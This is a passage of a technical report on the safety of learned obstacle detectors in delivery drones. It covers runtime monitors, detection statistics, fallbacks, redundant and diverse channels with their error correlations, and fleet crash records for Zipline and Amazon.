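A state monitor can't protect the drone from an obstacle that is missing from its input. If the illustrative detector misses a wire, the monitor has no distance to put in the formula, and the drone continues at full speed. The input manager doesn't catch the error either, because "no obstacle ahead" is a valid message. The monitor needs another source of obstacle data, such as a map or a second sensor, though parallel detectors can fail together.

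Some monitors check for signs that the network's output is unreliable. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much each image differs from the training data. For example, it may compress and reconstruct the image with an autoencoder and measure the error. Other monitors use the network's own confidence, or run several versions of the network and measure how much they disagree.

Researchers often grade out-of-distribution detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 can still be poor for flight. If the scores of both groups follow normal curves of equal width, it catches only half of the unfamiliar images when it flags 1% of familiar ones. To catch 90%, it must flag about 15% of familiar images. At ten familiar images per second, a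 1% rate produces 360 false flags per hour.

There is little flight evidence on such monitors. Lockheed Martin's missile-evasion project included monitors that compare the network's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation, but its account gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The autoencoder that Hsiao and colleagues tested in simulated drones worked very well, but it was meant to detect the effects of flipped bits, not unfamiliar images. A drone company shouldn't assume any particular detection rate until it has measured a monitor on its own flight images.

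Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would fail to flag some missed obstacles. A thin wire may cover only a few pixels in an otherwise ordinary image of a garden, so the image as a whole looks familiar. Wet lenses and fog are much easier to recognise because they change the entire picture.

Confidence is no better as a safeguard when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose a network chooses between "clear" and "obstacle", and the score for "clear" is higher by 2. The usual formula for converting scores to confidence gives

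$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2}} \approx 88\%.$$

In a simple ReLU network without constant offsets, tripling the brightness of every pixel also triples the output scores. If the network has two classes whose scores differ by 2, the difference becomes 6 and the confidence rises from 88% to 99.8%, although the brighter image contains no new evidence. Developers can adjust confidence to match the accuracy measured on test data, but the adjustment may not hold in conditions missing from those data. Many object detectors also assign confidence only to the objects they report, so a monitor has no confidence value to check when the detector misses a wire.

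Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the surrounding architecture keeps this behavior from affecting safety. For a detector, the architecture can do this only when the monitor catches the unexpected behavior.

### How many misses a monitor must catch

Let $c$ be the monitor's coverage, the share of the network's misses that it catches, and $s$ the chance that the fallback then prevents a crash. For a limit of $r$ harmful misses per encounter, the network's own miss probability may be as high as

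$$q_{\max} = \frac{r}{1-cs}.$$

If the illustrative drone's monitor catches 90% of misses and the fallback always works, the network's allowable miss rate rises from one obstacle in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If the fallback works only 95% of the time, the allowable rate is about one in 1,450.

The company then has to show that the monitor catches 90% of the detector's misses. A monitor with exactly 90% coverage would catch 29 misses in a row with a probability of $0.9^{29}$, or 4.7%. Testers therefore need 29 real misses, all caught, to claim 90% coverage with 95% confidence. If the monitor fails to catch one, they need 46 misses in total, provided they planned for that possibility in advance. At one miss per 1,000 encounters, collecting 29 takes about 29,000 encounters, or 290,000 flight hours. Testing the detector without a monitor takes 30,000 encounters without a miss, so adding the monitor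 barely reduces the testing required.

A better monitor leads to the same result:

| Coverage to demonstrate | Misses allowed from the network | Misses needed, all caught | Encounters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 | 5 | 25,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 29 | 29,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 299 | 29,900 |

When coverage is already high, raising it further relaxes the network's target by nearly the same factor as it increases the number of misses needed, so the total stays near $3/r$. At 50% coverage, the total is somewhat lower. The company also has to demonstrate the network's own miss rate. If it makes each claim with 95% confidence, it can guarantee only 90% confidence in both. A better network makes the coverage test even longer, because misses become rarer.

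Deliberately producing misses would break this link. If the detector misses half of the thin wires that testers hang against trees, about 58 staged encounters will produce 29 misses. At two minutes each, the encounters take about two hours of flying, though setting up different wires at different sites takes much longer.

However, the staged misses must resemble real ones. Suppose 80% of real misses come from glare, which the monitor always catches, and 20% from thin wires, which it never catches. The monitor would catch every miss in a test of 29 glare-induced misses, but its true coverage would be 80%. If the network misses one obstacle in 1,000, there would then be two harmful misses in 10,000 encounters, twice the limit. Covering the lens or adding random noise is even less informative, because a monitor can easily recognise such images. Testers need to know how often each cause occurs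 among real misses. They can learn this only from a collection of real misses or from separate evidence about each condition.

State monitors largely avoid this difficulty. An excessive tilt is equally dangerous whether a network or a test pilot commands it, so the Guardrails pilot could produce realistic dangers on purpose. For a learned controller, engineers can feed in bad commands from many starting speeds, tilts and winds. This is a good reason to accept a runtime monitor as evidence for a controller but give it little numerical credit for a camera-based detector.

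### False alarms

A monitor that intervenes too readily can cause more crashes than it prevents. If the illustrative drone's network misses one obstacle in 1,000, the drone would have 1e-4 crashes per hour without a monitor. A monitor with 90% coverage would prevent 9e-5 crashes per hour. But if it also triggers falsely once an hour, and one in 10,000 fallback manoeuvres ends in a crash, the false alarms would add 1e-4 crashes per hour, slightly more than the monitor prevents.

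At one false alarm every 100 hours, the added risk falls to a tolerable 1e-6 crashes per hour. But only about one alarm in 112 would be genuine, so staff who review alarms may start to dismiss them. ASTM leaves the designer to specify the acceptable false-alarm rate, which requires knowing how dangerous the fallback is.

### Fallbacks when perception fails

The fallback for a learned controller can be an ordinary controller that uses the same position and attitude data. Perception has no such simple replacement, because avoiding obstacles and choosing a landing spot both depend on it. On the X-62A, a human pilot can take over if perception fails. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight test, also includes a safety pilot. A delivery drone has nobody on board, and a remote operator may have only the drone's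 blurred image.

| Fallback | What it still needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Position estimate and spare battery | Only postpones the decision |
| Return | Position estimate and a route known to be clear | Obstacles may have moved |
| Land | A site known to be clear | People or wires may be below |
| Parachute | Enough height and a working release | The drone drifts and may hit someone |

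Hovering is a sensible first step if the problem may be brief, such as a few seconds of glare. The drone has to stop before it can hover. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, stopping takes 27 metres, plus another 15 metres for every second the monitor takes to detect the problem. That space must already be clear, so a drone that depends on this fallback should slow down wherever it can't detect obstacles that far ahead.

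If the camera doesn't recover, retracing the route is usually safer than flying straight home, because the drone has just flown through that space without hitting anything. During a delivery, the drone would climb back up the path it descended. Retracing still requires accurate positioning, and the recorded path won't show moving obstacles such as a swinging crane or another aircraft.

Landing straight down ends the flight soonest, but if the failed network was also responsible for detecting people below, the drone would descend without that check. Operators can survey emergency landing sites in advance, but a site that was empty during the survey may be occupied later. A separate downward-facing distance sensor can detect the ground but may not distinguish it from a person lying there.

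A parachute needs no camera, but the drone can't steer under it. From 100 metres, a drone that descends at 5 metres per second in a 6-metre-per-second wind drifts 120 metres. Under the earlier illustrative figures, each parachute descent over an area with 1,000 people per square kilometre kills 0.001 people on average. If the perception monitor raised a false alarm once every 100 hours and released the parachute each time, the drone would cause an average of 1e-5 deaths per hour, ten times the limit. JARUS also counts unplanned flight terminations as losses of control, and one every 100 hours is 100 times the rate allowed at SAIL IV.

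When several fallbacks are available, ASTM requires an order of priority and suggests choosing the one with the least risky outcome. For the illustrative drone, a reasonable order is to brake and hover, retrace the route, land at a surveyed site, and release the parachute only if the drone can no longer control its flight. The designer would have to test each step with the camera disabled and include in $s$ the chance that the step fails.

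## Redundant and dissimilar channels

A monitor can detect a missed wire only if it has a second source of obstacle data. Designers can add another computer, network or sensor to provide one. Engineers call each complete path from input to output a channel. If two detectors each miss one obstacle in 100 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in 10,000, which is the illustrative drone's limit. Independence is a reasonable starting assumption for chip failures, but a poor one for networks that process sensor data about the same wire.

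### Two or three identical computers

Let $p$ be the probability that one computer fails during a flight. If either of two computers can fly the drone and they fail independently, the drone loses both with probability $p^2$. This assumes the drone can tell which computer has failed. If both are running and disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. With three computers, a majority vote can usually identify the faulty one. The two-out-of-three arrangement fails if at least two computers fail, which has probability

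$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3 = 3p^2-2p^3.$$

The illustrative computer has 4,000 FIT of permanent faults, so $p$ is 2e-6 for a 30-minute flight. On paper, a second computer would reduce the 4,000 FIT to 0.008. No real pair does this well, because a single event, such as a battery failure, can stop both. Engineers represent these common-cause failures with the beta factor, $\beta$, the share of one computer's failures that strike all the computers together. For two computers,

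$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2.$$

The last column of the table uses an invented $\beta$ of 5%.

| Arrangement | Independent failures | With common causes |
|---|---|---|
| One computer | 4,000 FIT | 4,000 FIT |
| Two, either sufficient | 0.008 FIT | 200 FIT |
| Two out of three | 0.024 FIT | 200 FIT |

A third computer does nothing about the 200 FIT, but separate power supplies and cooling might reduce it.

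Two computers can also fail together when no single event stops both. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* explains such failures by conditions that make every component less reliable at once. Suppose half of the illustrative computer's failures occur on the one flight in 10,000 when the drone overheats. On such a flight, each computer has a 1% chance of failing. Both therefore fail on one flight in 100 million, which is 2,500 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

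Weight limits how many spares a small drone can carry. With the same rotors, the power needed to hover is proportional to mass^1.5. A 10 kg drone that hovers on 2,000 watts needs about 6% more power to carry and run a spare computer that weighs 0.3 kg and uses 30 watts. A 1 kg drone that hovers on 150 watts needs 68% more, which cuts its flight time by about 41%. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) notes that parallel perception channels also need extra computing and synchronisation. Running a second network on the existing computer is often cheaper than buying extra hardware for every drone in the fleet, but it doesn't protect against that computer failing.

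### Why a copied network repeats its mistakes

Two working computers that run the same frozen network on the same image give the same answer. *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (2020) skipped an experiment with identical networks because it could reveal only random errors, such as single-event upsets. Comparing two copies can therefore expose a broken chip or a flipped bit in a weight. But if the network misses a wire, both copies miss it and their outputs still match.

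Copies of the same software can sometimes avoid failing together if their inputs or internal states differ slightly. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes fault-tolerant computers that ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and survived 82% of software failures, because the copies were not in identical states. In another experiment, programs that had failed on one input failed again on a slightly different one between 0% and 99% of the time, depending on the fault. Similarly, a second camera could help when a reflection is visible from only one position, but it wouldn't help the network detect a type of wire it had never learned to recognise.

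### Programs written by separate teams

Separate teams can develop different versions to reduce the design faults that redundant channels share. Physical parts wear out independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that design faults can't be assumed to be independent.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two US universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their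 outputs with those of a reference program.

Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But at least two programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, while the individual failure counts imply about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. On each of two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also shared failures: one failed 2,297 times and another 936 times, and 325 of those failures coincided, where independence predicts two.

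Four programmers made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when precision is limited. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that programs could also fail together without identical faults, because the same input could trigger seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs.

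Voting still helped, with groups of three programs failing at an average rate of 0.00004, about a seventeenth of the rate for single programs. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups were less reliable than some individual programs, so the average is not evidence about a particular system.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of multi-version programming, and several of his former students blamed the result on a casual development process and inadequate testing. They cited their own experiment, in which 82 faults were removed from six programs before acceptance and only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. They also pointed to a NASA experiment with 20 programs, whose results also contradicted the assumption that versions fail independently, even though its development method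 was close to the one their critics recommended. A better process might reduce shared failures, but the critics hadn't measured by how much.

One of the critics also argued that a voter accepts a wrong answer only when programs give similar wrong answers. This distinction matters for programs with many possible outputs, but it matters little for obstacle detectors, because two detectors that miss a wire for different reasons both report clear air.

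According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used software diversity in the A320 family, although certification did not depend on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in requirements.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometrical mistake, even when they were written in different languages.

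Majority voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one program caused 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173, so much of the benefit came from outvoting one bad program. Voting is useful protection against such a program, but this result doesn't suggest that three good programs would be far better than one.

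### Some encounters are harder than others

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams aren't enough. Applied to detectors, their model gives each encounter $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the share of all detectors that teams might develop which would miss it. If two teams work independently, both detectors miss that encounter with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the operating profile gives

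$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the result under independence. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if every encounter is equally hard.

Suppose all misses occur in the hardest tenth of encounters, where each detector misses 10% of obstacles. Each detector then misses 1% overall. Both miss the same obstacle in $0.1 \times 0.1^2$ of encounters, or one in 1,000, even though the teams never influenced each other. If one detector missed an obstacle, the encounter is more likely to have been hard, so the other detector is more likely to have missed it too.

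The error correlation, $\rho$, expresses this overlap as a single number. It is 0 if misses are independent and 1 if two detectors miss exactly the same obstacles. For two detectors with the same miss probability $p$,

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

| Error correlation | Joint misses if each detector misses 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0e-4 |
| 0.01 | 2.0e-4 |
| 0.1 | 1.1e-3 |
| 0.5 | 5.1e-3 |
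| 1 | 1.0e-2 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the pair miss 11 times as many obstacles as the illustrative drone's limit allows. If each detector missed only 0.1% of obstacles, the pair could meet the limit with a correlation of up to about 0.099. Improving the individual detectors may therefore be easier than making them almost independent.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measures redundancy effectiveness, the share of the improvement expected under independence that voting achieves. For two equally good detectors, either of which can raise the alarm, this share is $1-\rho$. The pair with a correlation of 0.1 would score 90% even though its joint miss probability would be 11 times the target, so a safety case should state that probability instead.

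Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B]+\operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if the same encounters tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if the encounters that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, and the pair then does better than independence predicts. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They also warn that a very different second method can make the pair worse if it is much less reliable than the first.

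### How often networks make the same errors

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured the overlap for seven detectors in a driving simulator. They tested every pair on 2,000 images and also ran one of the detectors on images from cameras mounted side by side. The correlations in this table are calculated from their published results, assuming that both channels in a pair make the same number of errors. If the numbers differ, the correlation is higher.

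| Pair | Shared errors | Expected if independent | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same network, cameras 30 cm apart | 15.5% | 3.8% | 0.75 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, related designs | 14.5% | 3.6% | 0.72 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, different designs | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.41 |
| FCOS and SSD, different designs | 7.1% | 3.9% | 0.20 |

Different architectures clearly helped more than a second camera or a newer version of the same design. But even at a correlation of 0.20, the lowest of any pair, two detectors that each miss 1% of the time would both miss about 0.21% of the time. Adding the second detector would therefore cut misses by a factor of about five, compared with 100 if the misses were independent.

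Adding networks brought diminishing gains. The share of errors common to all of them fell from 9.6% with two networks to 5.0% with four and 4.4% with five. Five independent networks, each with a 20% error rate, would all be wrong only 0.03% of the time.

These correlations don't transfer directly to a drone. The detectors made errors on about a fifth of objects, the images were simulated, and the errors included false detections as well as misses. At a miss rate of 1%, the misses may occur mostly in a few very hard conditions, which could raise the correlation.

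Nagao and Machida didn't vary the training data or the random starting weights. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends both as sources of diversity. Networks with different starting weights can learn different solutions, but they still learn from the same examples and labels. If the annotators overlooked thin wires, all the networks learn to ignore them. Separately collected and labelled data address this problem more directly, provided the second set doesn't omit the same conditions.

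Better networks don't necessarily make more independent errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that using a different architecture may not prevent this. The paper studied language models rather than obstacle detectors, but its finding is a reason to remeasure the correlation between the channels' errors after each improvement.

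### A different sensor or a conventional detector

Two networks that share a camera both depend on its images. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) provide their own illumination. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a radar that keeps measuring distance while direct sunlight blinds the camera.

Dissimilar sensors can still have trouble with the same obstacles. Suppose a lidar's scan lines are 0.2 degrees apart. At 40 metres, roughly the distance the illustrative drone needs to detect an obstacle and stop from full speed, the lines are 14 centimetres apart. A horizontal wire can lie between them, and it is also hard for the camera to see because it covers so few pixels. Radar has coarser angular resolution than a camera and may not separate the wire from a building behind it.

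The next example is invented, and each detector misses nothing outside the conditions listed.

| Condition | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Joint misses overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 3% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 5% | 0 | 12% | 0 |
| Wires | 1% | 40% | 40% | 1.6e-3 |

Each detector misses 1% of obstacles overall. Combining them eliminates misses in low sun and rain, but the wires that both miss are enough on their own to put the drone at 16 times its limit, even if the sensors miss wires independently. To meet the limit, each would have to miss no more than 10% of wires. A designer should therefore choose a second sensor that can detect the obstacles the camera is worst at detecting, not just one that works differently from the camera.

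Shared equipment creates further common causes of failure. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* describes software faults that freeze or delay data before the channels are combined, and calibration faults that shift the sensors' measurements relative to each other while each sensor still appears healthy. Separate clocks, processors and calibration checks would reduce these risks but add weight and complexity.

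A conventional detector is not trained, so gaps in training data do not affect it. A simple lidar program can report any group of returns within the drone's stopping distance without recognising what they come from. Such a program is also easier to analyse than a network, though it may react to leaves or heavy rain. Amazon combines stereo vision with learned detection. The two methods process images differently, but both rely on cameras, so glare can affect both. Horizontal wires are also difficult for stereo cameras mounted side by side, because every point along the wire looks much the same.

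### Voting and false alarms

The drone can react when any detector reports an obstacle, or only when several agree. In the illustrative table below, each detector misses 1% of obstacles and falsely reports an obstacle in 0.01% of 12-image groups. The drone processes 3,000 groups an hour. The "hard tenth" column again assumes that all misses fall in the hardest tenth of encounters, and that the detectors miss independently of each other within that tenth.

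| Rule for reacting | Misses, independent | Misses, hard tenth | False alarms per hour, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1e-2 | 1e-2 | 0.3 |
| Either of two | 1e-4 | 1e-3 | 0.6 |
| Two out of three | 3e-4 | 2.8e-3 | 0.00009 |
| Both of two | 2e-2 | 1.9e-2 | 0.00003 |

Reacting to either detector gives the fewest misses but doubles the false alarms. If one needless manoeuvre in 10,000 causes a crash, as assumed earlier, 0.6 false alarms per hour cause 6e-5 crashes per hour, six times the allowance for missed obstacles. Requiring both detectors to agree doubles the misses but nearly eliminates false alarms if these are independent. False alarms can also be correlated, and at a correlation of 0.1, two detectors would produce 0.03 joint false alarms per hour, about 1,000 times the independent figure.

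Two-out-of-three voting can discard a correct detection from a dissimilar sensor. If glare blinds two camera networks and only the lidar detects the wire, the majority result is a miss. Voting can also perform worse than a single detector in hard encounters. If each of three detectors independently misses a certain kind of wire 60% of the time, the majority misses it about 65% of the time.

Nagao and Machida's results show that adding channels can lower overall accuracy. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. One network scored 0.522. With four different networks, accepting objects reported by at least half of them raised the score to 0.609, but adding a fifth network reduced it to 0.559. Adding a second camera lowered the score to 0.436 even when the system accepted every detection, partly because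 they judged both cameras' results against the central view.

A drone can also treat disagreement between its two detectors as a separate result, which *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* calls "undecided". For example, the drone could slow down and collect more images before deciding whether to turn. This disrupts the flight less than a full avoidance manoeuvre, but it doesn't help when both detectors miss the obstacle.

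### Measuring the correlation

Testing each detector separately doesn't show how often both miss the same obstacle. Testers have to run them on the same encounters and count joint misses. If each detector misses 1%, then 3,000 independent encounters without a joint miss show with 95% confidence that the joint miss probability is below 1e-3, which means the correlation between their misses is below about 0.09. Demonstrating the illustrative limit of 1e-4 still takes 30,000 encounters without a joint miss. A second channel allows the company to use less reliable detectors, but it doesn't shorten this test.

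Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independent failures at ultra-high reliability. The illustrative drone's limit is loose enough to test directly, so its developers have no good reason to assume independence.

Staged tests weighted by the operating profile can also save time here. If wires make up 1% of encounters, 600 staged encounters with varied wires and no joint miss would limit the contribution of wires to the joint-miss probability to 5e-5, leaving 5e-5 for all other conditions.

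Ordinary flight logs are less useful because they record disagreements between detectors but not joint misses. If only one detector reports an obstacle, someone can check the images to find out which was right, but if both miss it, the log gives no sign that an obstacle was there. Knight and Leveson describe a proposal for testing programs that has a similar flaw. Testers would run two versions of a program and accept any output on which the versions agreed, which would hide the failures that redundancy can't prevent. Drone testers therefore need obstacles at surveyed positions, or another record of what was there.

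A measured correlation also applies only to the detectors and conditions tested, and *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) limits its conclusions accordingly. For example, retraining both networks on the same new images could reduce each one's miss rate from 1% to 0.5% but raise their correlation from 0.1 to 0.3. The joint miss rate would rise from 0.11% to 0.15%, making the pair less safe even though each network had improved.

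## Reliability in service: accidents, changing conditions and software updates

A large fleet soon flies more hours than any test programme. 1,000 drones flying eight hours a day would take about five weeks to log the 300,000 hours needed to test the illustrative obstacle detector. However, those hours are evidence about the detector only if the operator would have noticed it missing an obstacle, and they apply only to the software and conditions at the time. Most published records lack the detail to check either point.

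### What fleet totals can support

Zipline has the largest totals. In July, Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.5 million commercial deliveries, and Uber and Zipline later announced totals of 2.7 million deliveries and 135 million miles. The accompanying safety claims use different thresholds. When it passed two million deliveries, Zipline claimed 125 million miles "without a serious injury". In slides on ICAO's website, it claimed no injuries at all in 2.3 million flights. Logistics Update Africa's *Zipline's 13X growth fuels US expansion, new hires* reports 135 million miles "without a safety incident", which is broader still.

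None of these claims gives a crash rate. Assuming the drones averaged 60 miles per hour, they flew 125 million miles in about 2.1 million hours, and the 3/r rule gives an upper bound of about 1.4 serious injuries per million hours. Crashes could be far more common. If each crash had the illustrative 1% chance of killing a bystander and otherwise hurt nobody, 300 crashes would still have a 5% chance of causing no injuries or deaths. That many crashes would be a rate of 1.4e-4 per hour, which is more than the illustrative drone is allowed. Uber and Zipline compare their record with the 600 crashes and 100 injuries that driving the same distance would cause, but a drone has no occupants to injure.

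The totals also combine different aircraft. Scientific American reports that Zipline built its network largely on its earlier fixed-wing model. Judging by the rounded totals, the first two million deliveries averaged about 60 miles each and the next 700,000 about 14. Drones probably encounter more obstacles per mile on these shorter flights.

Amazon says its drones make nearly 6,000 flights a day and delivered hundreds of thousands of packages in 2026, according to Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*. The Michigan drone hit a cable and crashed. Earlier in the year, another drone hit a block of flats, as Ryan reported in *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*. Assuming 300,000 flights of 15 minutes each, two crashes would be a rate of 2.7e-5 per flight hour, but news reports may not cover every crash.

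Official records have clearer definitions, but their labels can mislead. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, classes a December 2024 test crash as an accident, according to an unofficial copy of its record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. It classes an October 2025 collision with a crane as an incident, according to another unofficial copy, NTSB Reports (2025). Both drones suffered substantial damage, but a count of "accidents" would include only the test crash.

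Military figures cover more years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Lost $13M Drone in Mediterranean After Propeller Fell Off*, the US Air Force's MQ-9 Reapers averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, when the public data stop. The magazine gives no flying hours, but if the fleet flew 300,000 hours a year, again an assumed figure, the rate would be 2.4e-5 per hour. The Reaper record is a poor guide to learned components because pilots on the ground fly the aircraft, and Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* reports that investigators linked 12 non-combat losses since 2021 to mechanical failures and pilot mistakes.

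| Record | Numerator | Denominator | Reporting threshold | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline | 0 | 125 million miles | Serious injury | Company |
| Zipline slides | 0 | 2.3 million flights | Any injury or death | Company |
| Amazon in 2026, from Mint and Ryan | At least 2 | "Hundreds of thousands" of deliveries | A crash that reached the news | Press count, company total |
| Reapers, from Air & Space Forces Magazine | 7.2 a year | Flight hours not given | $2.5 million in damage, a destroyed aircraft, death or permanent total disability | Air Force |

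The table does not include an official crash count with matching flight hours for any delivery fleet, and an assessor would need both figures to check a limit like 1e-4.

### The update that stopped the motors

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones cut power to all six propellers in mid-air over the company's test range in Oregon. One fell from 217 feet and the other, four minutes later, from 183 feet. According to the NTSB finding reproduced by RecallCheck, the probable cause was a wrong altitude indication "from a recent software update".

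Drawing on NTSB documents that Bloomberg reviewed, Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reports that the update made the lidar more prone to false readings. These readings led the software to register the drones as landed and stop the motors. Bloomberg reported that rain caused the false readings, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area. The trigger is therefore less certain than the role of the update.

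The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal switches that closed on contact with the ground. People familiar with the design told Bloomberg that its software required two of the three sensors to agree before it treated the drone as landed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have stopped the motors. Amazon called the report misleading and said it had found other ways to replicate the switches. It later said it used multiple sensor inputs to prevent a repeat.

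None of these accounts mentions a learned component, so it is unknown whether one processed the lidar data. The crashes still show how one systematic fault can affect multiple drones in a fleet. If crashes were independent and occurred at the illustrative limit of 1e-4 per hour, the chance of a second drone crashing within four minutes would be about seven in a million.

### Two drones and one crane

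Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident* (2025) reproduces the NTSB's account of the collisions in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and sees no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | Workers raise a mobile crane |
| 09:47 | The first drone departs, with a planned altitude of about 200 feet |
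| 09:49 | It hits the boom |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | It hits the same boom |
| About midday | The next scan is due |

The crane operator estimated that the top of the crane was at about 197 feet and that the impacts occurred at 150 to 165 feet. The crew's scans were about five hours apart, so a crane raised at a random time between them would stand for an average of two and a half hours before the next scan. Until then, only onboard detection could have protected the drones.

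The NTSB narratives do not report whether the drones detected the boom, and it is unknown whether a learned component contributed. Amazon says it uses stereo vision to find static objects, so the network may not have been meant to detect a stationary boom. According to FOX Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*, an Amazon spokesperson said the company was confident there had been no issue with the drones or their technology, and that it had added visual inspections for cranes. If there was no such issue, the system as designed could not be relied on to avoid a crane on its route, which matters to an assessor at least as much as a malfunction would.

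The second drone departed about seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule that held departures on a route as soon as the operator lost contact with a drone would probably have prevented the second collision.

Drones have also struck thin cables. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it climbed away from a delivery, then landed safely. The NTSB told FLYING that this was a "non-action event" and did not investigate. In the Michigan crash that Mint describes, the drone also caught a cable while climbing, lost a propeller and came down on a garage. It is unclear from either account whether the drone detected the cable. An operator that logged only crashes would have missed the Waco strike, which was a useful warning about the more serious strike in Michigan.

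### Logging events and noticing a changed profile

An operator should record the hours, software version, site and number of obstacle encounters for every flight, because a count of failures is hard to interpret without them. It should also save the images and detection scores from before and after each avoidance manoeuvre, intervention by the monitor, lost contact, hard landing or unexplained change of speed. Ten images a second at 1 megabyte each come to 36 gigabytes an hour, so storing every image is expensive. A random 1% of them takes 0.36 gigabytes an hour and shows what ordinary flights look like.

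The lack of such records has been a problem with road vehicles. *Highway Investigation Report HIR-26-02* (NTSB, 2026), on crashes involving partly automated cars, lists the absence of federal data-recording requirements and manufacturers' poor awareness of crashes among the safety issues.

The operator can use the random sample to compare actual conditions with the assumed operating profile. If low sun rose from 3% to 6% of the illustrative drone's encounters, the expected number with low sun in 500 encounters would rise from about 15, with a standard deviation of about four, to about 30. A fleet of 100 drones flying eight hours a day collects 500 encounters in about six days.

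The next step is to calculate whether the change matters. In the weighted test described earlier, 3,000 low-sun encounters without a miss put an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the miss rate in that condition. At a 6% share, low sun alone contributes up to 6e-5, and the bound on the total rises from 9.8e-5 to about 1.3e-4. The detector hasn't changed, but the evidence no longer shows that it meets its limit. Another 3,000 low-sun encounters without a miss would be enough to show this again.

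Automated checks can compare brightness, contrast or a network's internal features with those of the test data. The operator has to limit the number of alarms, though, because fifty daily checks, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, produce one false alarm every two days on average.

These methods work poorly for conditions that the detector misses. If it misses every wire against trees, the operator can't tell from its reports that such wires have become more common, and needs utility maps, site surveys or human reviewers to count them. Amazon's problem with dust had a more visible cause. FLYING reports that after Amazon began flying in the Arizona desert, it discovered that dust could disturb its drones' altitude sensors, and paused its service from January to April 2025. Self-driving cars have similar gaps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers Zoox robotaxis whose software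 may not detect and respond to heavy smoke at emergency scenes.

### Misses that nobody noticed

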